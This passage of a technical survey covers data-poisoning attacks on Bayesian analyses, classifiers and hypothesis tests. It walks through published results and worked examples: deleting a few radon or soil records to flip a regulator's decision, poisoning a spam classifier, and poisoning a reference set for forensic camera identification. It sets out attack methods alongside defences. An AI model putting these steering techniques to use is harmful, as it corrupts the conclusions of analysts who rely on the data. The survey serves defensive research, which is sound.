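Now let a success be worth 1 to her, a failure −1, and a rejection 0. Approval is then worth 2θ − 1 on average for each use of the treatment, and its expected value is 0.039 on the clean data and −0.010 after the five deletions. Her choice depends only on the posterior mean of θ, so a wide posterior and a narrow one with the same mean lead to the same decision.

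Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, build their attack on this fact. A Bayesian analyst chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so her choice depends on the posterior only through the expected utilities. If the attacker wants her to choose action a*, he looks at the gap between each rival action a and his own:

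g(θ) = u(a, θ) − u(a*, θ)

She chooses a* when the posterior average of every such gap is below zero. With two actions there is only one gap, so the attacker has to push only one average past zero.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier's label for a single message. Under 0-1 utility, the label depends on the posterior average of p(spam | x, θ), so a spammer who wants the message accepted needs to push that average below one half.

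### Which records to change

The attacker has to know how much each record contributes to the gap. Let h(θ) be any quantity whose posterior average he wants to move. The effect of a small change in the weight of record i is

change in E[h(θ)] per unit of wᵢ = Cov(h(θ), ln p(dᵢ | θ))

where the average and the covariance are both taken over the current weighted posterior. The reason is that raising wᵢ shifts probability towards those values of θ that make the record more likely than it is on average. If h tends to be high at those values, its average rises. If h has no tendency to be high or low there, its average stays put, however surprising the record may be.

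In the example, h is 2θ − 1 and a success contributes ln θ. Both increase with θ, so their covariance is positive. It is 0.0094, so deleting one success lowers the gap by about that much. Five deletions should lower it by about 0.047, from 0.039 to −0.008. The exact result is −0.010 because each deletion slightly increases the influence of the remaining successes.

Such drift matters more when the attacker changes many records. Naveiro and colleagues' simplest attack calculates all the covariances once and changes the records at the top of the list. In their tests on simulated data, its effect stopped growing much as the budget increased, because the list was out of date. Their better attacks recalculate the covariances as they go. One version lets the weights take fractional values, improves them in small steps and rounds them at the end.

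Trying every possible set of deletions would take too long. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, show this for a data set of 16,560 businesses. There are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to remove just 0.1% of them, and checking every one at a minute per analysis would take about 10⁴⁸ years. They use the covariances too, but to warn honest analysts whose conclusions depend on a few records.

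In a survey of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, the effect of deleting 20 samples depended heavily on which 20 were chosen. Naveiro and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to hide a link between frequent flooding and zinc in the soil. They first ranked the samples by how strongly each one, taken alone, seemed to support the link, and deleted the top 20. This lowered the posterior median of the flooding effect to 0.27, but its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 95% probability, still lay above zero. Their own attack also deleted 20 samples, only eight of them from that top 20, and lowered the median to 0.04.

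### Steering the whole posterior or one number

Carreau and colleagues' attacker specifies a complete target posterior rather than a single number, then chooses weights for the records that bring the analyst's posterior as close to the target as possible, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A record loses weight if its average log-probability is higher under the analyst's current posterior than under the target. Specifying the whole posterior makes the attack more precise. In an experiment on Boston house prices, the attack reduced the estimated effect of the number of rooms and left the estimated effect of a house's age almost unchanged.

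| Source | Data | Records changed | Quantity attacked | Clean mean | Mean after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carreau and colleagues | House prices in Boston | 30 of 404 | Effect of number of rooms | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Carreau and colleagues | Small businesses in Mexico | 20 of 16,560 | Effect of microcredit on profit | −4.71 | 6.28 |
| Naveiro and colleagues | Soil along the Meuse | 20 of 152, deletions only | Effect of frequent flooding on zinc | 0.42 | 0.05 |
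| Naveiro and colleagues | Radon in Minnesota homes | 7 of 919, deletions only | Expected gain from remediation | 188 | −24 |

This precision limits how far the attacker can move the estimate, most clearly in the Mexican data, which come from a randomised trial that offered some businesses small loans. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) reports that one business in the treated group is so extreme that it alone determines the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Yet when Carreau and colleagues allowed their attacker one deletion and gave him a moderate target, he deleted a different business, and the mean rose only from −4.71 to −3.67. Deleting the extreme one would also have changed the estimated variability of profits, which his target required him to preserve. He deleted it only when they gave him a much more ambitious target.

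Attacks on a text-message classifier also had limited success. Carreau and colleagues trained a spam classifier on 979 messages, using 48 words as features, and tried to give the word "your" a negative weight, so that it would count as evidence of legitimate mail. On the clean data, the probability that the weight was negative was 0.006. A crude attack that changed 25 messages without regard for the other weights raised this above 0.9, but their more careful attacks never raised it that high. For the word "send", ten changes were enough. They do not report accuracy after the attack, so it is unclear how many messages the classifier mislabeled.

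Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker set targets for only the posterior averages he cares about. He minimises the sum of squared differences between the analyst's averages and those targets, without constraining the rest of the posterior. In a simulated regression with 200 records and two correlated predictors, he tried to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. He succeeded with 100 changes, but the second coefficient moved from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attacker who specified the whole posterior lowered the first coefficient only to 0.5 and kept the second near −0.6. The 100 changes amount to half of the data, an unrealistically large share chosen for illustration.

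An attacker can also target the analyst's uncertainty. In the same simulation, the attack raised the variance of the first coefficient from 0.014 to more than 0.2 while moving its mean by no more than about 0.15. An analyst who acts only when a credible interval excludes zero might do nothing, even though her best estimate had hardly changed.

#### Seven homes in Minnesota

The radon experiment is the only one of these that attacks a decision directly. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. A regulator must decide whether to order work to reduce radon in a new home in Lake County before anyone has measured the gas there. The work costs 2,000. If she leaves the home alone, the health cost is 700 for each unit of radon, up to a maximum. On the clean data the expected health cost is 2,188, so she orders the work.

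A developer wants to avoid this work. To make the attack harder to notice, he may delete homes only in counties other than Lake County. He can still influence Lake County's estimate because the regulator uses a hierarchical model, which estimates each county's radon level partly from the other counties. This is good practice when some counties have only a few measurements. Deleting seven homes in five other counties lowers the expected health cost to 1,976, and the regulator no longer orders the work. Most of the drop comes from a lower predicted level for Lake County, and the rest from a smaller predicted spread between homes, which makes very high readings seem less likely. The two homes he deleted in Carver County had low readings, so he did not simply remove the homes with the most radon.

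With six deletions, the same search reduced the gap to 0.0, which was not enough. An attacker therefore needs at most seven deletions, though a better search might find six homes that suffice.

### How cheap a reversal is and how much it costs

The figure of seven homes out of 919 measures effort, not harm. The harm is the expected utility the analyst loses by choosing the wrong action, judged by the clean posterior. For the regulator in Minnesota, this is 2,188 − 2,000 = 188, about 9% of the price of the work. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close. Their experiment is good evidence that an attacker can reverse a close decision with a few deletions, but it does not show how many of the regulator's other decisions are equally exposed.

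In the example with 100 trials, approval was worth 0.039 per use, so the regulator loses that amount per use if an attacker prevents approval. On the clean data, there is a 35% probability that the success rate is below one half and that rejection is the better choice. Had 80 of the trials succeeded, approval would have been worth 0.588, and the attacker would have had to delete 60 successes. An attacker can reverse a near-tie with few deletions, but the regulator then loses little, just as a classifier loses little when it mislabels an item whose possible classes are almost equally likely.

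Effort and harm rise together here only because the stakes are fixed and every success has the same influence. If each success were worth 1,000 and each failure −1,000, the same five deletions would cause a loss of 39 per use. In the microcredit trial, one extreme record can influence the result as much as many others combined. The posterior mean on clean data is a loss of 4.71 in profit per business. After 20 changes, it becomes a gain of 6.28, with a credible interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A government that expanded the scheme on this evidence would incur the loss for every business it reached. The attacker's gain can also differ from the defender's loss. If the developer in Minnesota would otherwise have had to pay for the work himself, he saves 2,000 by an attack that costs the regulator 188.

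As with planted records, a larger sample gives no protection if the attacker can tamper with the same share of it. With 5,200 successes in 10,000 trials, the probability that the success rate is below one half drops from 35% to about 1 in 30,000, yet deleting 400 successes, 4% of the records, still reverses the decision. Broderick and colleagues explain this pattern for a wide range of statistical methods. A conclusion's resistance to deletion depends on the ratio of signal to noise, where the signal is the distance from the estimate to the point at which the conclusion changes. In this example the signal is 0.02, and the noise is the variability of a single trial, about 0.5, which does not shrink as trials accumulate. The standard error does shrink, so a small standard error does not guarantee that a conclusion will survive deletions.

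They also show that a conclusion can be fragile even when the model is exactly right and the data contain no gross outliers. In several economics papers, they could reverse results by removing less than 1% of the sample. Other results held after they removed 5% or even 10%. An analyst can run this check on her own data before anyone attacks it. However, Nguyen and colleagues found their version of the check less reliable for hierarchical models like the one used for radon.

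### What the attacker has to know

Both attacks assume that the attacker has the full data set and knows the analyst's prior and her likelihood, which is the probability her model gives the data for each θ. To attack a decision, he must also know her utilities. Few real attackers would know so much, though Naveiro and colleagues defend the assumption as the natural benchmark for an informed attacker. In the example, if the regulator's true threshold is 0.45 because she values successes more than the attacker thinks, he would need 13 deletions to change her decision, so his five would fail.

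The attacker's ignorance of the analyst's prior seems to matter least. Carreau and colleagues planned attacks on the Boston data with one prior and tried them on analysts who used another. The attacks worked about as well as when the priors matched, probably because a vague prior has little influence beside 404 records. A confident prior gave some protection. When the analyst began nearly certain that the effect of the number of rooms was close to 3, the attacks reduced the estimate only to between 1.4 and 1.6, compared with between 0.4 and 0.8 for analysts with vague priors. But 3 was close to the estimate from clean data, and an equally confident prior centred on a wrong value would have limited the influence of honest data just as much.

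Noise in the data helps the attacker. In simulations with 100 records, Carreau and colleagues could hardly move the slope of a line with ten changes when the points lay close to it. When the points were widely scattered, ten changes reduced the slope from 0.3 to about 0.05.

Removing duplicates before the analysis is an obvious precaution, but it also discards genuine records that happen to be identical and does nothing against deletion. Neither paper tests an analyst who allows for the attack, so their figures cannot separate the loss caused by the attack itself from the loss caused by not knowing about it. An aware analyst would need a model of which records the attacker was likely to delete or repeat. Naveiro and colleagues note that existing Bayesian defences model attackers who alter inputs after training, and propose extending those defences to poisoned data as the next step.

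## What a learner gains from knowing how the fake data were made

The value of knowing how an attacker produces his records is easiest to calculate when he only adds fake records to genuine ones. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) compares a learner who knows the distribution of the fake records with one who does not. The attacker is blind too, in that he knows only the general family to which the genuine distribution belongs. He doesn't know the distribution itself, the training data or the learning algorithm.

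Each record that reaches the learner is genuine with probability 1 − ε and fake with probability ε:

p(z) = (1 − ε) f(z | θ) + ε g(z)

f is the distribution of genuine records, g is the distribution of fake records, and θ is the unknown quantity the learner wants to estimate. The poisoning rate ε is the fraction of all received records that are fake. Both learners know ε. The informed learner also knows g, while the uninformed learner knows only a family of distributions that contains g.

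Unlike an unaware defender, the uninformed learner knows how many of her data are fake, so she can choose her method accordingly.

### The best available guarantee

Beatson and colleagues judge each learner by her minimax risk. Any rule for estimating θ does better for some true values than for others. Its guarantee is its average squared error in the least favourable case, and the minimax risk is the best guarantee that any rule offers:

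minimax risk = min over rules of max over θ of E[(estimate − θ)²]

Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1 and the learner has no data. Her squared error could be as high as 2.25 if she guesses 0.5, but it cannot exceed 1 if she guesses 0. No other guess has a lower maximum squared error, so the minimax risk is 1. For the uninformed learner, the worst case is taken over g as well as θ.

To show that no rule can do better than a certain level, Beatson and colleagues use Le Cam's method. It takes two candidate values of θ and asks how easily the data could tell them apart. If both candidates produce similar data, no estimate can be close to the truth in both cases. For squared error and n records, this gives

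minimax risk ≥ (gap²/4) × (1 − √(nD/2))

The gap is the distance between the candidates, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of a received record under the two candidates. Beatson and colleagues print gap²/2 instead of gap²/4, but gap²/2 cannot be right for squared error. With candidates at −1 and 1, it would imply that no guess can guarantee an error of 1, yet a guess of 0 always has an error of 1.

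The bound applies to every learning algorithm, however slow. The attacker tries to make D small for every pair of candidate values because he doesn't know which value is true.

### The bounds for the two learners

The attacker spreads his fake records evenly over the whole range of possible values, which has volume V, if the learner is informed. If the learner is uninformed, he draws them from the same family as the genuine data. The least favourable case is then that the fake records come from the second candidate's distribution when the genuine ones come from the first's, and vice versa.

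Beatson and colleagues express the damage as an effective sample size, the number of clean records that would give the same bound:

Informed learner, even spread: at most n(1 − ε)²V/ε

Uninformed learner, imitation: at most n(1 − 2ε)²/ε, for ε between 1/4 and 1/2

Uninformed learner, ε of 1/2 or more: 0

With 10,000 records, a poisoning rate of 40% and V = 1, the formulas give 9,000 for the informed learner and 1,000 for the uninformed one. The 9,000 figure is no real restriction, because only about 6,000 of the records are genuine.

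The imitation formula makes no sense at low poisoning rates, where it implies that fake data help the learner. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS 2016 (now NeurIPS) pointed out that with 10% fake data, the formula multiplies the effective sample size by 6.4. The excess comes from a loose inequality in the proof, and the published paper claims a reduction in effective sample size only for poisoning rates above 25%.

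The formula for evenly spread fake data also requires the genuine data to be spread out, a condition Beatson and colleagues do not state. Suppose possible values run from 0 to 1, but all the genuine ones lie within a thousandth of each other. If 80% of 10,000 records are fake, the formula gives an effective sample of at most 500. But the narrow cluster would contain about 2,000 genuine records and only about eight fake ones, so the learner could use nearly all the genuine records.

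### How the attack slows the informed learner

A constructed example avoids both problems because it allows exact calculation. Each record is +1 or −1, θ is the average of the genuine records, and 40% of the records are fake.

Suppose the informed learner knows that the fake records are fair coin flips, which average 0. The average of all the records she receives then tends towards 0.6θ, so she divides it by 0.6 to estimate θ. This corrects the distortion but also magnifies the sampling error. If θ is near 0, the average of 10,000 records is typically off by 0.01, and her estimate is off by 0.017, as if she had 3,600 clean records. The fake records still add noise because she does not know which ones they are. If she did, she could discard them and have 6,000 clean records.

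Fake records hide the truth better when they imitate data from the wrong candidate. Suppose the true average is either +0.1 or −0.1, and 40% of the records are fakes drawn from whichever candidate is false. The average of all the records the learner receives is then +0.02 or −0.02. These two values are a fifth as far apart as they would be on clean data, so the learner needs about 25 times as many records to tell them apart.

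The table gives Le Cam's bound on the typical error (the square root of the risk) in these cases when the learner receives 100 records. A learner who always guessed 0 would have an error of 0.1.

| Data received | Distance between the received averages | Lower bound on typical error | Records at which the bound reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake records | 0.20 | 0 | 100 |
| 40% coin flips, informed learner | 0.12 | 0.063 | 277 |
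| 40% imitation, uninformed learner | 0.04 | 0.089 | 2,500 |

### The error that more data do not remove

In this example the uninformed learner never finds θ, however many records she collects. The bound in the last row still reaches zero eventually, but a lower bound of zero does not show that she can learn θ, and Beatson and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight.

Suppose the received average settles at −0.1. Then θ is 0.5 if all the fake records are −1, and −0.83 if they are all +1. Both explanations fit the data equally well at any sample size. Her safest estimate is the midpoint, −0.17, which may be wrong by as much as 0.67. Beatson and colleagues allow such fake records in their example of estimating a mean, so their bound for the uninformed learner there is much too optimistic for large samples.

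The same calculation works for other poisoning rates. The table gives the largest error that can remain with unlimited data:

| Poisoning rate | Informed | Uninformed | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When half the data are fake, the uninformed learner can guarantee no better result than she could by guessing 0 without looking at the data. This agrees with a proof by Beatson and colleagues that an attacker who fakes at least half the data can make any two candidates produce identical data.

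Knowing only the poisoning rate helps fairly little here. At a rate of 40%, it lowers the worst error from 0.80 to 0.67, and also knowing g removes the rest. Knowing only the rate can even increase the error in a particular case. If θ is 0.5 and all the fake records are −1, the unaware defender estimates −0.1 and is off by 0.6. The learner who knows only the rate is off by slightly more, because it must also guard against the possibility that the fake records are all +1.

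These are worst cases, and a blind attacker can't reliably cause them. If he sends only −1s and θ is −1, he does no damage. The table also lists errors in an estimate, not in labels, so it doesn't directly show how much a classifier loses when its defender is unaware of an attack.

### Whether a defender could learn how the fake records were made

The same NIPS reviewer objected that most real learners will not know the poisoning rate. The informed learner's estimate depends heavily on that rate. If the received average is −0.1 and she knows that all the fake records are −1, she estimates θ at 0.29 for a rate of 30%, 0.5 for 40% and 0.8 for 50%. She cannot tell from the data which rate is right, because each rate, paired with its estimate, gives the same average.

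She might learn g from fake records that someone has caught. With a known rate of 40% and 100 confirmed fakes, her uncertainty about the average fake record would add a typical error of no more than 0.067 to her estimate, a tenth of the uninformed learner's worst error. This holds only if the confirmed fakes are typical of the rest, and a defender probably catches the clumsier ones.

Another approach is to use an attack to learn about the attacker. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack*, describe the attacker by what he believes about the defender's model, which changes he can make, and what he wants to achieve. They study evasion and leave poisoning to later work. They assume the defender knows the general form of the attacker's decision problem and sees exactly how he changed each input, which is more than most defenders see.

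#### Many attackers, one attack

Even so, the learner can't identify the attacker from the attack alone. Suppose an attacker alters only the first of two features. He may believe the model ignores the second, be unable to change it, or care only about an output that depends on the first.

Choi and colleagues prove a general version for linear models that predict one or more numbers, and an attacker who wants to push the prediction as far as possible from its original value. For any observed attack, and any fixed two of the attacker's beliefs, abilities and aims, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. Learning two of them therefore does not reveal the third. When the abilities are the unknown, Choi and colleagues choose limits under which every attack that uses the full budget is equally harmful, so the observed attack is optimal only because it ties with many others.

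The defender therefore needs prior probabilities. Choi and colleagues look for the attacker who maximises

λ ln p(beliefs, abilities, aims) + ln p(observed attack | that attacker's best attack)

The first term favours attackers she already considered likely, and the second favours those whose best attack resembles the one she saw. A larger λ gives more weight to her prior, which makes sense if she thinks the attacker is careless. To evaluate each candidate attacker, she has to find his best attack, so the search has two levels, like the poisoning attacks on linear classifiers.

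A fuller version of the paper, which calls the method SHERLOC, reports that on linear models it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but learned little about the attacker. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer and 0 is no better than a naive guess, SHERLOC's score for recovering the attacker's abilities fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.17 with eight and 0.07 with sixteen. It fell this far even though the defender already knew how unequal the attacker's abilities were in different directions, but not which directions those were.

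With polynomial models, the scores for abilities and aims stayed close to 1 at sixteen features. A linear model responds to a given change in the same way everywhere, so the defender learns little from further attacks. With a polynomial model, the best change depends on the input, so the defender can use different attacks to rule out different attackers. The attacker's beliefs remained hard to recover. In one test with twelve features, the score for beliefs was 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 attacks and no more than 0.50 after 5,000.

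#### What the inferred attacker is worth

A defender may not need to identify the attacker exactly, since two attackers who would make the same changes call for the same defence. Choi and colleagues tested this by training models against simulated attacks from three attackers: the one the defender assumed before seeing any attack, the one she inferred, and the true one. They report how much the model improved when the inferred attacker replaced the assumed one, as a fraction of the improvement when the true attacker did.

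| What she inferred | Model and data | Improvement with the true attacker | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Linear, energy use | 0.14 in R² | 99–100% |
| Beliefs | Linear, handwritten digits | 6.5 points | 95–97% |
| Beliefs | Linear, breast cancer | 4 points | 89–99% |
| Beliefs | Quadratic, handwritten digits | 3 points | 100% |
| Aims | Quadratic, handwritten digits | 2–3 points | 72–105% |

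R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the model explains, and points are percentage points of the probability given to the correct class. On the handwritten digits, the linear model's defender achieved nearly all of the possible improvement, although she scored only about 0.1 on recovering the attacker's beliefs. Studying observed attacks helped, at least with the attacker's aims. A defender with the same background information but no attacks to study achieved only 15–20% of the improvement.

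The percentages are high partly because there was little to gain. Capturing 96% of a possible 6.5 points raises the probability of the correct digit by about 6 points. Choi and colleagues also left out settings in which even knowing the true attacker hardly improved the defence, including those for abilities, where the possible gain was generally below 0.02. Their starting defender already trained against an attacker, but the wrong one, so the table measures the gain from correcting an attack model. A defender who had never considered attacks might gain more.

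## Identifying a source when reference and test data are both tampered with

The combined effect of poisoning and evasion can be solved exactly for one simple kind of decision. Suppose a forensic analyst wants to know whether a particular camera took a disputed photograph. She compares it with a collection of photographs from that camera. A forger can slip his own pictures into the collection and process the disputed photograph to hide its origin.

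In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) reduce this problem to sequences of symbols. A source X produces symbols independently, each with a fixed probability. The defender does not know these probabilities, but she has a reference sequence from X as training data. She then receives a test sequence and must decide whether it also came from X.

The attacker supplies a fraction α of all the reference records the defender receives. When the test sequence comes from source Y rather than source X, he may also alter it, with an average distortion of at most L per symbol. A false negative is a Y sequence that the defender accepts as coming from X, and a false positive is an X sequence that she rejects. She knows α but not which records are fake or how the attacker chose them. Her position is that of Beatson and colleagues' uninformed learner, except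 that she also faces evasion.

### The test for a clean reference

Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, had already solved the version without poisoning. The defender counts how often each symbol occurs in the two sequences, ignoring the order, and measures how much the frequencies differ:

h(v, t) = D(v‖u) + (m/n) × D(t‖u)

Here v is the set of frequencies in the test sequence (length n), t is the set in the reference sequence (length m), and u is the set in the two sequences pooled. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with base-2 logarithms. If the test and reference frequencies are identical, h is 0. The larger h is, the less likely it is that one source produced both sequences.

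The defender accepts the test sequence if h is below a threshold λ, minus a small correction that shrinks to zero as the sequences grow. She chooses λ to limit the probability of a false positive to at most 2^(−λn). With λ = 0.01 and a test sequence of 1,000 symbols, this allows about one false positive in a thousand. λ is called the false positive exponent because it sets how fast the probability falls as n grows.

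The rule does not depend on the attacker's budget L. It accepts as few sequences as the false positive limit allows, so no other permitted rule has fewer false negatives, however the attacker alters his sequence. A defender who does not know of evasion therefore uses the same rule as one who expects it. The bell-curve defender had to move her threshold once she knew of the evasion, because she was minimising her total error and could accept more false positives in return for fewer false negatives. Here the false positive limit is fixed, and the defender has already reached it. Any loss from unawareness in this model must come from the poisoning.

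Evasion can still defeat the defender. The attacker succeeds if his distortion budget is at least the earth mover's distance between Y and X, also called the transport cost. This is the least total distortion needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability from one symbol to another adds the amount moved times the distortion of changing the first symbol into the second. Suppose X is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, Y is a fair coin, and changing a flip adds a distortion of 1. The attacker must turn 20% of all Y's flips from heads into tails, so the distance is 0.2. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, introduced the term security margin for the largest budget at which the defender can still tell two sources apart. With a clean reference, the security margin for these coins is 0.2.

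### Allowing for the worst possible fakes

Now suppose the reference contains 1,000 genuine flips of X, 300 of them heads, and the attacker adds 200 heads. The defender receives 500 heads in 1,200 flips, or about 42%. She knows that 200 of the flips are fake (α = 1/6), but, as with Beatson and colleagues' uninformed learner, more than one explanation fits what she received:

| Genuine flips | Fake flips | Reference the defender receives |
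|---|---|---|
| 300 heads, 700 tails | 200 heads | 500 heads, 700 tails |
| 500 heads, 500 tails | 200 tails | 500 heads, 700 tails |

Her limit on false positives has to hold whatever X is and whatever the attacker added. She must therefore accept test sequences with 30% heads, those with 50%, and everything in between. Her rule becomes

accept if min over Q of h(v, (t − αQ)/(1 − α)) ≤ λ, less a small correction

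Q is the distribution of the records she removes as suspected fakes. She considers every Q that the reference could contain and uses the one that makes the remaining records most similar to the test sequence. Barni and Tondi prove that for long sequences this is a dominant strategy, meaning that, whatever the attack, no other rule within the false positive limit has fewer false negatives. She can apply it without knowing Y.

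In the example, the attacker wins without altering the test sequence, because the defender accepts sequences with 50% heads. He moved the reference from 30% to 42% heads, and her own precaution extends the range she accepts from 42% to 50%.

### When the attacker wins

The general result uses the L1 distance between two distributions, which is the sum over all symbols of the absolute difference between their probabilities. It is twice the total variation distance, and for two coins it is twice the difference in their probability of heads, so X and Y in the example are 0.4 apart. In the limit of long sequences and a small λ, the attacker wins if he can turn Y, at a transport cost of at most L, into some distribution V with

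Σ |V(i) − X(i)| ≤ 2α/(1 − α), summed over the symbols i

To win here means that the defender cannot make both error probabilities fall exponentially as the sequences grow. The proof follows the two sides' moves:

1. The attacker mixes fakes with distribution Q into the reference, which becomes (1 − α)X + αQ.
2. The defender removes suspected fakes with distribution Q′ and rescales what is left to get X + (Q − Q′) × α/(1 − α).
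3. With a very small λ, she accepts the test sequence only if its distribution V equals this result for some Q′. The difference between V and X must then be (Q − Q′) × α/(1 − α).
4. Two distributions are never more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so V can be at most 2α/(1 − α) from X.
5. The attacker can reach any V within that distance. He adds fakes of the symbols that are more common in V than in X, and the defender has to allow for fakes of the symbols that are less common.

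The attacker then only has to bring the Y sequence to such a V, which he can do if the transport cost is at most L.

The attacker has to poison the reference before he sees the sequence he will later disguise. Barni and Tondi show that this does not reduce the set of sources he can pass off as X. Unlike the defender, he needs to know Y's probabilities, and he can plan the poisoning from those because the frequencies in a long Y sequence will be close to them.

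#### Exchanging fakes for alterations

For the two coins, the attacker wins if L + α/(1 − α) is at least 0.2. The term α/(1 − α) is the number of fake records per genuine one.

| Share of test flips he may change (L) | Fakes needed per 1,000 genuine records | Poisoning rate α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1/6 (16.7%) |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

For every fake record the attacker adds per hundred genuine reference records, he needs to change one fewer test flip per hundred. The effects of the two attacks add up here, whereas in the bell-curve example the combined damage was greater than the sum of the separate effects. An attacker with many sequences to disguise may prefer poisoning, because the same fakes help with all of them, while he has to alter each test sequence separately.

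Poisoning helps the attacker more when some alterations cause more distortion than others. In a constructed example, pixels have a brightness of 0, 1 or 10, and distortion is the change in a pixel's brightness. X produces these levels 60%, 40% and 0% of the time, and Y produces them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. To turn Y into X without poisoning, the attacker must darken a tenth of all pixels from 1 to 0 and another tenth from 10 to 0, for an average distortion of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 per pixel. If one reference record in eleven is a fake with brightness 10, the attacker can leave the bright pixels alone and only darken the pixels that go from 1 to 0, for an average distortion of 0.1. A poisoning rate of 9% reduces the distortion needed for evasion by 91%, because the fakes make the largest changes unnecessary.

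With no evasion, the smallest poisoning rate that defeats the defender is d/(2 + d), where d is the L1 distance between the sources. Barni and Tondi call this rate the blinding corruption level. It reaches its maximum of one half when the two sources have no symbols in common. At that rate, the attacker can therefore make any two sources indistinguishable, which agrees with the proof by Beatson and colleagues for learners who do not know how the fakes were made.

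### The defender who takes the reference at face value

The outcome for a defender who is unaware of the poisoning follows from Barni and Tondi's definitions, though they do not analyse this case. She uses the rule for a clean reference, so for long sequences and a very small λ, she accepts a test sequence only if its frequencies match those of the reference she received, (1 − α)X + αQ.

If the attacker adds only heads, the share of heads in the reference is 0.3 + 0.7α. This reaches 50%, the share in an unaltered Y sequence, when α is 2/7. With 1,000 genuine flips, that takes 400 extra heads, twice as many as he needs against the aware defender. If he can also change a tenth of the test flips, he only has to raise the reference to 40% heads, which takes a poisoning rate of 1/7.

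| Share of test flips he may change (L) | Aware defender accepts Y from | Unaware defender accepts Y from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | α = 1/6 | α = 2/7 |
| 0.1 | α = 1/11 | α = 1/7 |
| 0.2 | α = 0 | α = 0 |

The unaware defender withstands more poisoning before she makes a false negative because she does not remove any tails, so the attacker has to produce the entire shift in the reference himself. Her advantage is larger if Y lands heads only 10% of the time. The aware defender is again defeated at a poisoning rate of 1/6, since her limit depends only on the distance between the sources. To deceive the unaware defender, the attacker would have to dilute 300 genuine heads with 2,000 fake tails, a poisoning rate of 2/3.

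#### What happens to genuine sequences

The shifted reference also makes the unaware defender reject sequences that come from X. At α = 1/7 her reference contains 40% heads, but a long X sequence still contains about 30%. However slightly the attacker shifts the reference, there is some λ below which she rejects genuine sequences almost every time, and rejection becomes more likely as the sequences get longer.

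Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, consider a defender who compares the test sequence with an assumed distribution, which amounts to having an extremely long reference. Her false positive probability stops falling exponentially as the test sequence grows once the divergence of the true source from the assumed one reaches her threshold. If a coin lands heads 30% of the time and she assumes 40%, the divergence is about 0.031. For a test sequence of 1,000 flips, a threshold of 0.031 is meant to allow only about one false positive in two billion. A defender who tolerates a higher false positive rate sets a lower threshold, and she then rejects nearly all long genuine sequences.

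A stricter limit helps only partly. Suppose she raises the threshold to 0.072 and so accepts sequences with between 25% and about 56% heads. Most genuine sequences now pass, but the false positive exponent is only about 0.009, not the 0.072 she intended. She also accepts Y sequences with 50% heads, so the attacker no longer has to alter them. With a clean reference and the same threshold, she would have rejected them.

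Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also find that, in the worst case, the error exponent falls in proportion to the square root of the divergence between the assumed and true distributions, so even a very small error in the reference does disproportionate harm. They conclude that these tests are more sensitive to a wrong assumed distribution than to tampering with the test sequence, when both changes stay within a given divergence.

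### Why one type of error is not enough

We can't tell from false negatives alone whether a defender is better off knowing about the poisoning, because a defender who rejected every sequence without looking at it would have none. At L = 0 and a poisoning rate between 1/6 and 2/7, the unaware defender catches the Y sequences and the aware defender misses them, so counting only false negatives would favor the unaware defender. Yasodharan and Loiseau note in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* that a defender can always make one type of error arbitrarily rare, at the expense of the other, by giving the same answer every time.

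Barni and Tondi score their game only by false negatives because they allow only rules that keep false positives within the limit under every possible attack. The unaware defender's rule does not meet that condition, so her false negative rate is not comparable with the aware defender's.

The next table includes both types of error. Its results are for long sequences, a very small λ, no evasion, and equal numbers of X and Y test sequences. The attacker shifts the reference towards Y as far as possible without overshooting.

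| Poisoning rate | Aware: false positives | Aware: false negatives | Unaware: false positives | Unaware: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, below 1/6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1/6 to just below 2/7 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2/7 to 1/2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clean classifier makes no errors in this limit, so the total loss under 0-1 loss is 50 points in the first two rows and 100 in the third. In the first row, the whole loss is due to unawareness, because the aware defender still tells the sources apart perfectly. In the second, the attack accounts for all 50 points, because both defenders get half the sequences wrong. In the third, the attack and unawareness account for 50 points each. The unaware defender is wrong every time, because her reference looks exactly like Y.

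Which defender does better in the second row depends on how bad each type of error is. In Yasodharan and Loiseau's game, the defender minimises the false negative rate plus γ times the false positive rate, where γ reflects how common attackers are and how much each error matters. By this measure, the loss in the second row is 1 for the aware defender and γ for the unaware one, so the unaware defender does better if γ is below 1. This happens because of the strict limit on false positives. An aware defender free to minimise the weighted sum could also reject everything and do no worse than the unaware one.

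An attacker who cannot alter the test sequence and only wants Y sequences accepted gains nothing by poisoning an unaware defender's reference at rates below 2/7. He might still poison it because he expects the defender to be aware. An attacker might also poison the reference to make the defender reject genuine sequences, which would be an availability violation.

#### Knowing the wrong poisoning rate

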